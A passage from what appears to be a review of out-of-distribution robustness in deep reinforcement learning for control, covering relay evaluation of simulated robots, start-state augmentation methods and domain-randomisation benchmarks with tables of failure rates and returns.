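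An expert also supplies only one good action for each state, but a robot can run well with several gaits, so a policy with a different but equally fast gait would show a large action error. The error on the expert's states doesn't account for the scores in the task. The two methods' scores differ by 12.7 points on the medium dataset, where their errors are almost identical, and by 3.4 points on medium-replay, where their errors differ more. Nguyen and Yoo also treat the higher scores as a sign of robustness, because a robot running under its own policy often drifts into unfamiliar states. But a policy that only chose better actions in familiar states would also score higher.

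## Tests that start the agent in states it did not reach itself

A tester can place the agent in an unfamiliar state, let it act, and record only the outcome. Unlike comparing actions, this requires no reference policy, and the agent's mistakes can accumulate as they would in use. The tester must be able to set the environment's state, and must choose states from which some policy could still succeed.

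### Random actions, human players and edited games

Witty and colleagues tried several ways of producing such states in the video game *Amidar*. The player moves along a grid of 88 line segments, earns points the first time it crosses each one, and dies if it touches any of five enemies. The agent was a deep Q-network, which uses the last four screen images to estimate the value of each of five possible moves and picks the one with the highest estimate.

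The researchers got states that the agent could have reached but normally didn't by letting it play for 100 to 900 steps and then forcing 10 or 20 random actions. They also used positions from games played by four people and from the middle of other trained agents' games. They created states that no sequence of moves could produce by editing the game before it began. They removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy along its path, added a segment, marked one to four segments as already filled, or put the player on a random square.

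Performance fell most when the test began with segments already filled or with the agent on a random square. The agent mostly stood still, and it often died without crossing any segment. In one example, filling one segment cut the reward to about a tenth, although it left the agent no farther from completing the level.

Witty and colleagues also trained a separate agent on each edited version to see how much reward was available there. These agents reached 90 per cent of the ordinary score with random starts and 77 per cent with filled segments, so a lack of available reward does not explain the original agent's collapse in those states. With fewer enemies, the separately trained agent reached only 14 per cent, which is odd because fewer enemies should make the game easier. That score is therefore not a useful baseline for that condition.

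Training until the score stopped improving made the agent slightly worse in unfamiliar states than stopping earlier. Starting each training episode with 50 random actions helped most, nearly doubling the reward from human starts and in all the edited games. This suggests that narrow training data were part of the problem. But this agent chose among a few discrete moves, so the size of these drops doesn't carry over to PPO, SAC and TD3 in continuous control.

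### Relay evaluation

Lan and colleagues applied agent swapping to simulated robots. In relay evaluation, a "stranger" agent controls the robot first, and the test agent takes over partway through the run.

They call a state controllable if it occurs at step $t$ of some high-return run of length $T$, with

$$t \le T - L,$$

where $L$ is the number of steps that the test agent will have to survive. The condition means that at least one policy has kept the robot going for another $L$ steps from that state.

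Each stranger makes 200 runs from the usual start. Lan and colleagues keep the 100 runs with the highest returns and draw five states from each, which gives 500 test states per stranger. The test agent has to continue for 500 steps from each state. It fails if the simulator ends the episode early, usually because the robot has fallen. As a check, the strangers also continue from their own states.

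The experiment used 160 agents, ten for each combination of four robots and four algorithms. The robots were Humanoid, Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. Lan and colleagues left out HalfCheetah because its simulator doesn't stop when the robot falls over. The algorithms were SAC, TD3, PPO and a variant of PPO trained to withstand disturbed observations (SA-PPO on Humanoid, ATLA-PPO on the others).

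### Failure rates on four robots

The table gives average failure rates in per cent for the three standard algorithms. The third column is the strangers' failure rate on their own states.

| Robot | Strangers | Strangers' own rate | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | SAC | 0.9 | 38.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Humanoid | TD3 | 0.6 | 33.6 | 60.5 | 78.4 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 3.9 | 48.8 | 77.8 | 81.6 |
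| Walker2d | SAC | 0.8 | 26.9 | 35.9 | 87.0 |
| Walker2d | TD3 | 0.3 | 22.7 | 36.9 | 84.3 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 0.0 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 70.1 |
| Hopper | SAC | 0.4 | 32.6 | 44.1 | 62.1 |
| Hopper | TD3 | 0.5 | 31.9 | 19.8 | 70.2 |
| Hopper | PPO | 0.9 | 23.8 | 34.5 | 56.5 |
| Ant | SAC | 0.6 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Ant | TD3 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Ant | PPO | 1.0 | 2.6 | 10.0 | 3.5 |

On Humanoid, SAC agents failed in 38.0 per cent of takeovers from another agent trained with the same algorithm, TD3 agents in 60.5 per cent and PPO agents in 81.6 per cent. When these agents started from states they had reached themselves, they failed in 0.6 to 3.9 per cent of cases.

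Comparing algorithms within a row is fairer, because the algorithms face nearly the same states. SAC had the lowest failure rate in 11 of the 12 rows. The exception is Hopper with TD3 strangers, where TD3 failed in 19.8 per cent of cases and SAC in 31.9 per cent. PPO had the highest rate in eight rows and tied with TD3 for the highest in another. On Ant, every algorithm failed in 10 per cent of cases or fewer, and PPO did better than TD3. Lan and colleagues attribute the low rates to Ant's four legs, which make it hard to knock over.

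The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because PPO trained for one million steps and SAC and TD3 trained for three million. On Humanoid, PPO's ordinary return was still comparable, at 5,173 against 5,011 for TD3 and 5,646 for SAC. On Walker2d it was only 4,185, against about 5,600 for TD3 and about 5,700 for SAC, so some of PPO's failures there may come from shorter training.

Results also varied a lot between agents. The 38.0 per cent for SAC on Humanoid has a standard deviation of 33.9. If the ten test agents per algorithm count as independent, the gap between SAC and PPO in the same-algorithm test is about 3.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between SAC and TD3 is only about 1.6 standard errors.

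Some strangers also leave harder states than others. On Walker2d, SAC agents failed in 26.9 per cent of takeovers from other SAC agents but in only 14.5 per cent of takeovers from the lower-scoring PPO agents. Lan and colleagues also trained 40 SAC humanoids with random settings and used the ten best as strangers. SAC's failure rate then fell from 38.0 to 16.6 per cent, and the researchers suggest that slower runs are easier to take over. The SA-PPO humanoids had the highest ordinary return, 6,614, and left the hardest states. SAC failed in 83.8 per cent of takeovers from them, PPO in 92.9 and TD3 in 96.2. A high failure rate can therefore reflect how fast the robot was moving at the handover as well as how unfamiliar its pose was.

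### What happens after a takeover

Each humanoid agent has its own posture, so an agent that takes over has to move the body from the previous agent's posture to its own without falling. Most failures happen during this change. When SAC took over from other SAC agents, it failed within 50 steps in 21.1 per cent of cases, within 100 steps (1.5 seconds) in 30.7 per cent and within 500 steps in 38.0 per cent.

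After such a takeover on Humanoid, a SAC agent tended either to score about as much as the strangers or to score very little. It averaged 2,733 points over the 500 steps when it survived, compared with 2,743 for the strangers from those states, and 319 when it failed.

Lan and colleagues also checked whether the simulator's rule for ending episodes was too strict. They let the robot continue past the point where the simulator would have stopped it, and counted a run as failed if its return stayed below a threshold. The failure rate was 30.6 per cent with a threshold of 500 points and 32.5 per cent with a threshold of 1,500, so few runs had returns between the two. An average over many such runs could decline smoothly as the starting states move away from the training distribution, even though in each run the robot either recovers almost completely or collapses. The system $x' = 1.2x + u$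 likewise either recovers or diverges, depending on which side of its point of no return it starts.

### Distance and the choice of test states

Relay evaluation has no graded measure of distance. Its results are sorted by the algorithm that produced the states, so they cannot be drawn as a decay curve. Nobody can tell from SAC's 38.0 per cent whether the failures came from the states farthest from its own. With the saved agents, a researcher could find out by measuring each test state's distance to the nearest states in the test agent's own runs and plotting the failure rate against it. (SAC's value estimates were lower in the states where it failed, but a value estimate is a prediction of return and does not measure distance.)

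The test states are also limited to those that trained agents visit in successful runs, so they include few stumbles and no shoves. An agent could pass every relay test and still fall when someone pushes it. A good controller could handle many states that never occur in any trained agent's gait, and the method cannot find them.

### Starting training from other agents' states

If narrow training data cause these failures, training from more varied states should reduce them. Lan and colleagues tested this by training up to 16 extra SAC agents and collecting states from the best three quarters of their runs. A new SAC agent then started about 90 per cent of its training episodes from those states. These episodes lasted at most 100 steps each, so they would make up a little under half of all training steps if the robot never fell.

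The table shows the new agents' failure rates, in per cent, when they took over from the SAC strangers of the original test.

| Extra agents supplying states | Humanoid | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 26.9 | 32.6 |
| 1 | 55.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| 2 | 41.5 | 20.0 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 11.4 | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 13.2 | 6.1 | 4.4 |

Only the starting states and the length of some episodes changed, while the robot, the physics, the learning algorithm and the number of training steps stayed the same. This is strong evidence that narrow coverage causes much of the drop. The extra agents were all SAC agents, but the benefit extended to strangers trained with other algorithms. With eight extra agents, the failure rate on Humanoid fell from 33.6 to 7.3 per cent for TD3 strangers and from 48.8 to 24.8 per cent for PPO strangers.

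States from a single extra agent raised the failure rate on Humanoid to 55.7 per cent. Lan and colleagues suspect that the new agent overfitted to that one agent's runs. Chance may also have contributed, because the ordinary SAC agents varied so much. Going from eight extra agents to 16 brought no further gain on Humanoid, possibly because a humanoid can run in more ways than 16 agents can cover.

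### Self-Trajectory Augmentation

Training 16 extra agents as well as the original takes about 17 times as long as training the original alone. Lan and colleagues therefore developed Self-Trajectory Augmentation (STA), which starts the agent in states it has already visited.

During training, STA keeps a store of states from which the agent has done well. A state enters the store if the rewards over the next 50 steps add up to more than a threshold $\omega$. The algorithm sets $\omega$ so that about three quarters of the states from the latest round of training pass. The sum is a rough test of whether a state is controllable. The return of the whole run would be a worse test, because an exploratory action much later may have caused a fall unrelated to that state.

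About 10 per cent of episodes start normally. For each of the others, STA draws five candidates at random from the stored states whose 50-step reward is at least

$$\frac{\omega_{\max}}{\gamma},$$

where $\omega_{\max}$ is the highest threshold so far and $\gamma$ is a setting of 1 or more (here it has nothing to do with discounting). If $\omega_{\max}$ is 300, the setting for Humanoid, $\gamma = 1.0$, admits only states that scored at least 300. The setting for Walker2d and Hopper, 1.6, admits scores down to 188. The algorithm then resets the simulator to the candidate with the lowest estimated value, $Q(s,\pi(s))$, and lets the agent act for 100 steps. In this way the agent practises in states that it once handled well and may since have forgotten.

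With STA, SAC's failure rate on Humanoid fell from 38.0 to 5.8 per cent for SAC strangers and from 83.8 to 25.2 per cent for SA-PPO strangers. Its ordinary return was no lower (5,899 with STA, 5,650 without), and training took no more steps. Choosing difficult states accounted for much of the gain. The failure rate was 19.7 per cent when STA picked a stored state at random, 8.5 per cent when it picked the lower-valued of two candidates, and 5.8 per cent when it picked the lowest-valued of five.

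On Hopper, STA reduced the failure rate for SAC strangers only to 9.8 per cent, while the method with 16 extra agents reduced it to 2.6 per cent. Lan and colleagues think this is because a one-legged robot can hop in so few ways that 16 agents cover most of them. They also compared values of $\gamma$ on the same strangers that they used for the final results, so the STA figures may be somewhat optimistic. STA also needs a simulator that can restore any past state, because nobody can put a real humanoid back into the middle of a stride.

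### Coverage and the accuracy of what the agent learns

Keeping old data is not enough for this benefit. Lan and colleagues gave SAC a replay buffer that held all three million steps of training instead of the last million. For SAC strangers, the failure rate on Humanoid was 34.1 per cent, little better than before, and on Walker2d it rose from 26.9 to 41.3 per cent. The larger buffer contains the old states, but only with the actions that earlier policies took there. STA returns the agent to those states, so the agent learns what its current actions lead to.

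The agent also doesn't need to have practised in every state on which it is tested. In a t-SNE plot, the states that STA had stored are more varied than those of any single agent, but they leave many areas of the strangers' states uncovered. Such plots are weak evidence about distance. If this one is roughly right, practice in varied postures taught the agent how to correct postures it had never been in.

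Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) studied coverage and accuracy together in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. Their method, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with an exploration phase of random length that ignores the reward. The agent then starts the task from wherever it ended up and learns only from what follows. This resembles the random starting actions of Witty and colleagues, but the exploration is more deliberate.

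The main test was a gridworld of four rooms connected by doorways. The agent trained on 200 versions of the task and was tested on 200 others, with combinations of doorways and goal that it could not have encountered in training. Explore-Go improved the test results of a deep Q-network and PPO. It also helped SAC in two simulated control tasks, turning an object with a finger and reaching a target with an arm.

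A rival method that explored throughout training covered a larger share of the possible states and actions, but it did worse on the new versions and estimated values less accurately. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that extra states help less when the agent learns wrong values for them, which can happen when it reaches a state once while exploring and never sees what its own policy would achieve there. They acknowledge that their experiments don't fully isolate this effect. Most of their tasks involve reaching a place, where a poor action wastes time, whereas a walking robot also has to keep its balance.

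### Held-out regions and swapped starting states

In offline reinforcement learning, a tester can delete part of the dataset before training and then start the agent in a state that the remaining data doesn't cover. *RAD* (2026) did this with AntMaze, a task in which a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. *RAD* removed every recorded run that entered the maze's bottom-right region and then started the test episodes there.

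The AntMaze score is the percentage of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal. With the full dataset and the usual start in a medium-sized maze, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data, scored 65.8. DiffuserLite, which plans by generating future states, scored 78.0. After the deletion, both scored 0 when started in the missing region. Two other methods also scored 0 there, but they had scored 0 with the full dataset too, so their scores can't show whether the deletion hurt them.

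RAD searches the dataset for a nearby state on a successful run and plans a path to it. Its score fell from 86.7 to 36.7. In a larger maze with the region's data removed, RAD also scored 0. When 20 per cent of that data was kept, RAD scored 47.8 there and the other methods still scored 0.

Missing data may not explain all of these drops. The paper reports no score for agents that trained on the full dataset and started from the same corner, so its results don't rule out that the route from there is harder. Deleting whole runs also removed data from the rest of the maze.

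A second experiment in the paper trained agents on the "medium-replay" datasets, then started them from states recorded while a robot acted at random instead of the usual starting states. CQL's score fell from 95.0 to 63.6 on Hopper and from 77.2 to 50.6 on Walker2d. However, the score of one method, MOPO, doubled on Walker2d, from 39.0 to 78.6. Unfamiliar starts are unlikely to have caused that increase, and the scores for the usual and new starting states may come from different training runs. The new states may also not have been very unfamiliar, because a medium-replay dataset includes the early part of an agent's training, when its behaviour was close to random. The experiment also had no check that the states were controllable.

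*DiSA-IQL* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tests generalisation to new goals with a simulated soft snake robot that has to crawl to a target. The training targets lay in one half of a ring around the robot, and the test included targets in the other half. The robot's state contains its position relative to the target, so new targets also produce new states. The paper's method is Implicit Q-Learning with an added penalty for rarely seen actions.

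According to the test description, the agents faced targets in both halves of the ring, and the published success rates appear to combine results from both. If half the targets were familiar, and the agents did as well on those as in a separate test with only familiar targets, their success rates on new targets would be much lower than published. The last column shows the rates calculated this way.

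| Method | Familiar targets only | Test with new targets | Implied rate on new targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 99.2% | 58.8% | 18% |
| CQL | 65.8% | 33.2% | 1% |
| Implicit Q-Learning | 93.3% | 75.8% | 58% |
| DiSA-IQL | 100% | 91.2% | 82% |

The methods rank in the same order under both readings, but the size of the drop differs. For imitation, it is 40 percentage points under one reading and 81 under the other.

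A small shift in the starting state can be enough to make a controller fail. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Linear Quadratic Regulator for Robotic Control Tasks*, trained a network to imitate an expert that balances a pole on a cart. The cart started between −1 and 1 in training, with the pole upright. The network failed to stabilise the system when the cart started at 1.2 with the pole tilted by 0.1. A starting position of 1.2 is an expansion level of only 0.2 relative to the training range. The state was controllable, because another controller that had learned a model of the system from the same data succeeded from it. This is a single example, and the network learned by imitation, not by reinforcement learning.

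### Recovery and handover tests since 2025

*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent work to relay evaluation, tested large pretrained policies that control robot arms using camera images and a written instruction. The benchmark replays a recorded series of actions until something has gone wrong, such as a lost grip, and then hands control to the policy. On one of its two sets of tasks, all six policies succeeded in at least 85 per cent of trials from normal starts. The policy with the best score from normal starts, 98.8 per cent, recovered in only 48.0 per cent of trials, and the best recovery rate of any policy was 64.4 per cent.

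These recovery rates depend partly on how the benchmark filters scenarios. It keeps a scenario only if four reference policies together succeed in 2 to 18 of 20 trials. This ensures that recovery is possible, but it also removes the easy cases, so the rates don't measure how often a policy would recover from an average mistake.

Many of the scenarios come from the failures of particular policies, which relay evaluation leaves out. On the other set of tasks, policies recovered from their own failures in 15 to 20 per cent of trials, while other policies recovered from the same states in 58 to 70 per cent. Some of this gap comes from selection, since these states are in the benchmark because their source policies failed there. The gap still shows that an agent's own mistakes can lead it to controllable states that it handles badly.

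On legged robots, the problem appears when the robot switches from one trained skill to another. In *Discovery of skill switching criteria for learning agile quadruped locomotion* (2025), a real four-legged robot failed when it switched directly from a bounding policy to a separately trained galloping policy. The switch sometimes triggered the robot's power protection and shut it down. *PingpongDuo* (2026), which describes humanoid robots that play table tennis, uses much the same remedy as Lan and colleagues. It trains the footwork policy from states in which the striking policy leaves the robot, and trains the striking policy from states in which the footwork policy leaves it.

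According to *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), widening the range of states from which every skill can start does not scale when a robot must chain many skills together. Some researchers therefore adjust each skill so that it ends in a state from which the next can begin.

Other studies test whether humanoids can get up from the ground. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a simulated humanoid started in poses such as kneeling, sitting and lying on its back, and got up in 93.4 per cent of 10,000 trials. For *ReLoco* (2026), experimenters kicked a standing real humanoid 47 times. In 34 of those trials it fell with the policy still in control, and it got up every time. In eight others the hardware protection triggered immediately, so the 34 falls may exclude the most violent cases. Even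 setting those eight aside, 34 successes in 34 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8 per cent.

These results show that many fallen poses are controllable. They don't measure degradation outside the training distribution, because the policies were trained to get up from the ground. The results also depend on what counts as success. *UniReLo* (2026) counts a recovery only if the robot gets up, resumes walking on command and doesn't fall again. In its tests, a weakened version of the policy sometimes brought the robot to standing height with its feet so badly placed that it could not walk.

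Designers who choose the starting poses can also miss some that occur in use. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained recovery policies to rescue a robot while another policy was still learning its task. It tested them from randomised poses, which for a four-legged robot were always face-up. The learning policy could also leave the robot face-down, so the states the recovery policy had to handle in use were, if anything, harder than those in its test.

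## Tests that change the physics or add noise

Many studies start every episode in the usual pose but make the robot heavier, the floor more slippery or the sensors noisier than in training. These tests are closer to what happens when a policy moves from a simulator to a real robot than tests that place the agent in an unfamiliar state without changing the physics. But they are harder to interpret, because altered physics can take the agent to new states and also make its old actions wrong.

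### Families of tasks

A contextual Markov decision process is a family of control tasks that share their states and actions but differ in their physics or rewards. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) writes it as

$$(\mathcal{C},\ \mathcal{S},\ \mathcal{A},\ \{P^c\},\ \{r^c\},\ \gamma),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the sets of states and actions, and each context $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$ is a list of settings such as mass and friction. $P^c(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of the next state in that context, $r^c$ is the reward, and the context stays fixed within an episode. In the tests described here the reward function usually stays the same. The agent trains on one set of contexts and then faces another without further learning, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. Usually the policy cannot observe the context.

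A small change to the earlier system with a point of no return shows what a change of context can do. Let

$$x' = 1.2x + bu, \qquad |u| \le 1,$$

where $b$ is the strength of the actuator. Suppose an agent trained with $b = 1$, from starts between 0 and 4, and learned the best policy, which brings $x$ to zero at once if it can and otherwise brakes fully. Then the actuator loses 30 per cent of its strength.

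In state 0.5, which is familiar from training, the agent brakes by 0.6. This used to bring it to zero but now leaves it at 0.18, and the best action is now 0.86. From a start at 3, the agent needs 12 steps instead of 5 to get within 0.1 of zero, though it never leaves the range of its training states. From a start at 4, it drifts to 4.1, 4.22 and further into states it has never visited. Full braking is still the best action there, but no policy could have recovered from that start because the point of no return has moved from 5 to 3.5.

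The parameter changed by 30 per cent in all three cases, but someone who knows only the parameter and the return cannot tell whether the agent chose a wrong action in a familiar state, reached an unfamiliar state, or could not have succeeded whatever it did. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) makes a related distinction between the reality gap, the difference between simulated and real environments, and the performance gap, the difference in how well a policy does in them.

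A mathematical bound limits how much a change in physics can shift the states a policy visits, but it is too loose to be useful for a walking robot. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) considers two environments whose next-state probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon$ for every state and action. In an episode of $H$ steps, the probability that a policy is in any given region at a given step then differs by at most $H\epsilon$. With 1,000 steps, this bound exceeds 1 once $\epsilon$ is above 0.001, so it rules nothing out. In a deterministic simulator, any change in mass that alters the next state even slightly makes $\epsilon$ equal to 1.

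### Early tests of altered parameters

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) uses three versions of each of six control tasks. The default version has fixed physics. The random version draws each parameter from an interval around its default value, and the extreme version draws it from the two intervals on either side. For HalfCheetah, motor power is 0.9 by default, 0.7 to 1.1 in the random version, and 0.5 to 0.7 or 1.1 to 1.3 in the extreme version. Torso density and joint friction vary in the same way. An episode counts as a success if the robot walks 20 metres.

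Averaged over the six tasks, PPO succeeded in 78 per cent of episodes when it was trained and tested on the default version, and in 71 per cent when both versions were random. In tests outside the training range, it succeeded in 48 per cent. The decline was much steeper on Hopper, from 86 to 40 to 10 per cent. These figures don't form a decay curve, because the 48 per cent is a geometric mean of three transfers (default to random, default to extreme, and random to extreme). The size of the drop also depends partly on the ranges, which Packer and colleagues chose by hand so that an agent trained on the default version would struggle in the random one and fail in the extreme one.

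More extreme physics can make a task easier. In MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill, PPO scored 90 per cent outside the training range and 84 per cent inside it. The tests outside the range included many cars with a strong push, which reached the top easily.

In videos, Packer and colleagues also saw that HalfCheetah agents trained on the random and extreme versions leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer strides, even under normal physics. These agents could also recover after falling on their faces. Training on varied physics can therefore change which states an agent learns to handle, as well as how it acts in them.

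In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) measured how agents performed under disturbances of different sizes. They added Gaussian noise to the observations or actions, or varied the walker's mass, friction, gravity and wind. They changed these physical parameters either at every step or once per episode. The table gives PPO's average return on Walker2d over 12 trained policies, with a column for each scale of test disturbance.

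| Disturbance | Trained without it: 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Trained at 0.2: 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | 3,724 | 2,522 | 938 | 3,036 | 1,304 |
| Action noise | 3,679 | 2,096 | 920 | 3,044 | 1,952 |
| New physics every step | 3,756 | 3,134 | 2,529 | 3,225 | 2,660 |
| New physics every episode | 3,725 | 3,229 | 2,462 | 2,985 | 2,468 |

At a scale of 0.4, PPO lost three quarters of its return with noise in the observations or actions, and about a third with altered physics. The scales are not equivalent, so these losses don't show that noise is worse than altered physics. Training with noise helped against noise, but training on varied physics did not help against varied physics on this robot. It did roughly double HalfCheetah's average performance across disturbance levels.

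Zhao and colleagues also compared PPO with TRPO, its predecessor, and DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, on five tasks with four disturbances each. No algorithm consistently had the largest area under the curve of return against disturbance. However, reducing PPO's hidden layers from 64 units to 16 increased the area in all 20 combinations of task and disturbance, and adding an entropy bonus increased it in 18. An apparent difference between PPO and SAC could therefore come from network size, and PPO can have an entropy term too. These gains don't necessarily mean that performance fell more slowly, because a higher return at low disturbance also increases the area.

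Across seven variants of PPO, higher training returns correlated with smaller areas in 18 of the 20 combinations. With only seven variants, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.75 to be distinguishable from chance, and three of the 20 were that strong. This is limited evidence that training return is a poor guide to robustness.

A poorly chosen score can also make a fragile agent look robust. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) applied sudden, lasting disturbances to a pole balanced on a cart. SAC sometimes scored higher than agents that kept the pole up for longer. Glossop attributes this to the scoring formula, which averages over the steps an agent lasts, so failing quickly can improve the average. PPO withstood these disturbances best overall.

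### Transfer between physics engines

A tester can replace the whole simulator instead of changing one parameter. In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) trained TD3 and SAC agents in either the MuJoCo or the PyBullet physics engine and tested them in both. They averaged the returns over 100 training runs.

| Task | Trained in | Tested in | TD3 | SAC |
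|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | MuJoCo | MuJoCo | 199 | 199 |
| Inverted pendulum | MuJoCo | PyBullet | 112 | 130 |
| Inverted pendulum | PyBullet | PyBullet | 182 | 153 |
| Inverted pendulum | PyBullet | MuJoCo | 2 | 2 |
| Ant | MuJoCo | MuJoCo | 600 | 138 |
| Ant | MuJoCo | PyBullet | 345 | 448 |
| Ant | PyBullet | PyBullet | 2,012 | 956 |
| Ant | PyBullet | MuJoCo | −1,407 | −155 |

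On the pendulum, SAC lost less performance than TD3 when moved from MuJoCo to PyBullet. With 100 runs each, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Both algorithms failed almost completely when moved from PyBullet to MuJoCo, so the direction of transfer mattered far more than the algorithm. A distance between the two simulators could not predict this effect of direction, because it would be the same both ways.

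The Ant results are harder to compare. SAC scored higher in PyBullet than in MuJoCo even when it had trained in MuJoCo, so equal returns in the two engines may not mean equal skill. Changing the engine also changed the network's inputs, because most of the observed numbers in one of the two versions were dummy variables.

### Five levels of domain randomisation

Domain randomisation is training across randomly varied physical parameters. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared its effects on PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, but not TD3. TD-MPC2 learns a model of the system and uses it to plan. The 18 tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, whose simulated systems include a walker, a hopper, a cheetah, pendulums and a robotic finger.

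Each algorithm trained either with normal physics or at one of four levels of randomisation. The table gives the ranges as percentage changes from each parameter's normal value. (The main text also lists gravity among the varied properties, but the published ranges do not include it.)

| Parameter | Narrow training | Moderate | Broad | Extensive | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | ±15% | ±20% | ±30% | −50% to +80% | 15–30% below or above |
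| Damping | −30% to +50% | −40% to +70% | −50% to +100% | −70% to +200% | 30–50% below or 50–100% above |
| Actuator strength | ±15% | ±20% | ±30% | −50% to +60% | 15–30% below or above |
| Friction | ±30% | ±40% | ±50% | −70% to +100% | 30–50% below or above |
| Link length | ±5% | ±10% | ±15% | ±20% | 5–15% below or above |

Of the two kinds of test, the nominal-centred test uses the same ranges as Narrow training, and the shifted test uses the values on either side of those ranges. For each test, Hamed and colleagues drew 15 environments once and ran every agent for 10 episodes in each. All agents therefore faced the same physics, which removes one source of chance.

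All three algorithms could benefit from randomisation, but none benefited consistently more than the others. SAC improved substantially on the walker standing and walking tasks. In several other cases, broader randomisation reduced performance.

Broad and Extensive training include every value in the shifted test, but agents trained this way did not consistently outperform agents with Narrow or Moderate training. On a task where a finger spins an object, all three algorithms did well in the shifted test after Narrow training, even though Narrow training excludes the test's conditions. In the nominal-centred test, Narrow training often improved on normal training, and wider training ranges could undo the gain. The nominal-centred result is less surprising, because the test draws from the same ranges as Narrow training.

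The results appear as box plots, without a table of scores. They cover two test regimes, which is enough to compare training methods but not to estimate how fast each algorithm's performance declines.

### Why wider training may not help

Hamed and colleagues suggest that broad randomisation makes the learning problem harder and leaves less experience in any one region. The parameter ranges show how strong the second effect is. The following figures give the share of training episodes in which all five parameters fall within each test's range, assuming training draws them uniformly and independently.

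| Training level | All five in the nominal-centred range | All five in the shifted range |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100% | 0% |
| Moderate | 15% | 0.2% |
| Broad | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Extensive | 0.16% | 0.19% |

Extensive training includes the shifted test conditions in its range, but only about 1 training episode in 500 uses them. The test conditions therefore lie in a low-density region of the training distribution, in the sense used earlier for states. The agent also learns from similar physics, so this share understates its relevant experience, but it still rarely practises the test conditions themselves.

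A second possible cause is that the policy has to compromise between physical settings that it cannot tell apart from its observations. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a badly chosen range can expose an agent to opposing experiences. Giving the policy the physical parameters, or a memory from which to infer them, could remove the need to compromise. More training would help only with scarce experience. An experiment that varied training time and access to the parameters separately would show which cause matters more.

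The choice of agents also limits the conclusions. Hamed and colleagues tested only the best training run for each configuration, so the spread in their box plots comes from the 15 environments and includes no variation between runs. If Narrow training beats Broad training on a task, the cause may be one lucky run. The best run in training may also not be the most robust, given the negative correlations Zhao and colleagues found between variants of PPO.

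The 15 environments are also a small sample. Each of the five parameters in the shifted test can be above or below its normal range, which gives 32 combinations, so at least 17 are untested. Some combinations, such as a light body with strong motors, may be easier than normal physics, as in MountainCar.

### Recent benchmarks with noise and altered physics

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of more than 60 tasks to which a tester can add disturbances. The disturbances can act on what the agent observes, on the action it sends, or on the environment. Each can be random noise, an attack designed to do harm, or a change in the robot's body or surroundings. The tester also decides how often a disturbance occurs and whether it is present in training or only in the test.

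Gu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions in HalfCheetah. PPO's performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when PPO had trained without that noise, and SAC's also fell under disturbance. On Ant, noise every 50 steps hurt PPO more than noise every 100 steps. Disturbances chosen by a language model between 0.2 and 0.8 reduced performance more than random values from the same range. The results are plotted as curves without a table of values, so they don't give a rate of decay for either algorithm.

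Noise levels have the same problem with units as distances between states. An error of 0.1 radians in a joint angle is about 6 degrees, but an error of 0.1 radians per second in a joint velocity of 10 radians per second is only 1 per cent. An agent that relies mainly on velocities could look robust for this reason alone.

Other recent comparisons give some numbers, but they measure different things.

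- *RE-SAC* (2026) varied body mass, inertia and joint damping on four robots. Ordinary SAC had an average rank of 2.42 among four algorithms, slightly better than the 2.67 of RE-SAC, the paper's own robust version. RE-SAC came first in 4 of the 12 combinations and SAC in 2. Ranks don't show how much return any algorithm lost.
- *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) added noise and external disturbances to a single control system. Squared tracking error rose by 7.6 to 10.5 per cent for a classical controller and the reinforcement-learning agents. DDPG was the most sensitive, while TD3 gave the smoothest control. One level of disturbance gives only two points on a curve.
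- *DR-SAC* (2025) tested agents that had learned from fixed data. When a pendulum's mass changed by 120 per cent, its robust version of SAC earned over 40 per cent more reward than ordinary SAC.
- *Effective Reinforcement Learning Control using Conservative Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) suddenly raised HalfCheetah's friction after 300,000 training steps and let training continue. At 2.5 times the original friction, SAC became unstable and did not recover its earlier performance. This measures relearning after a change, whereas zero-shot tests allow no learning.

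Benchmarks from late 2026 treat randomised training as a standard reference. *ControlHarbor* (2026) includes SAC agents trained on varied physics, on the grounds that an agent trained only on normal physics is an unfair standard for robustness. However, "SAC with domain randomisation" can mean very different training data, because the ranges differ widely. *RobustRLlib* (2026) trains its randomised SAC agents with several parameters kept within 10 per cent of normal, while the Extensive level of Hamed and colleagues lets mass vary from half to 1.8 times normal.

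### Separating new states from new physics

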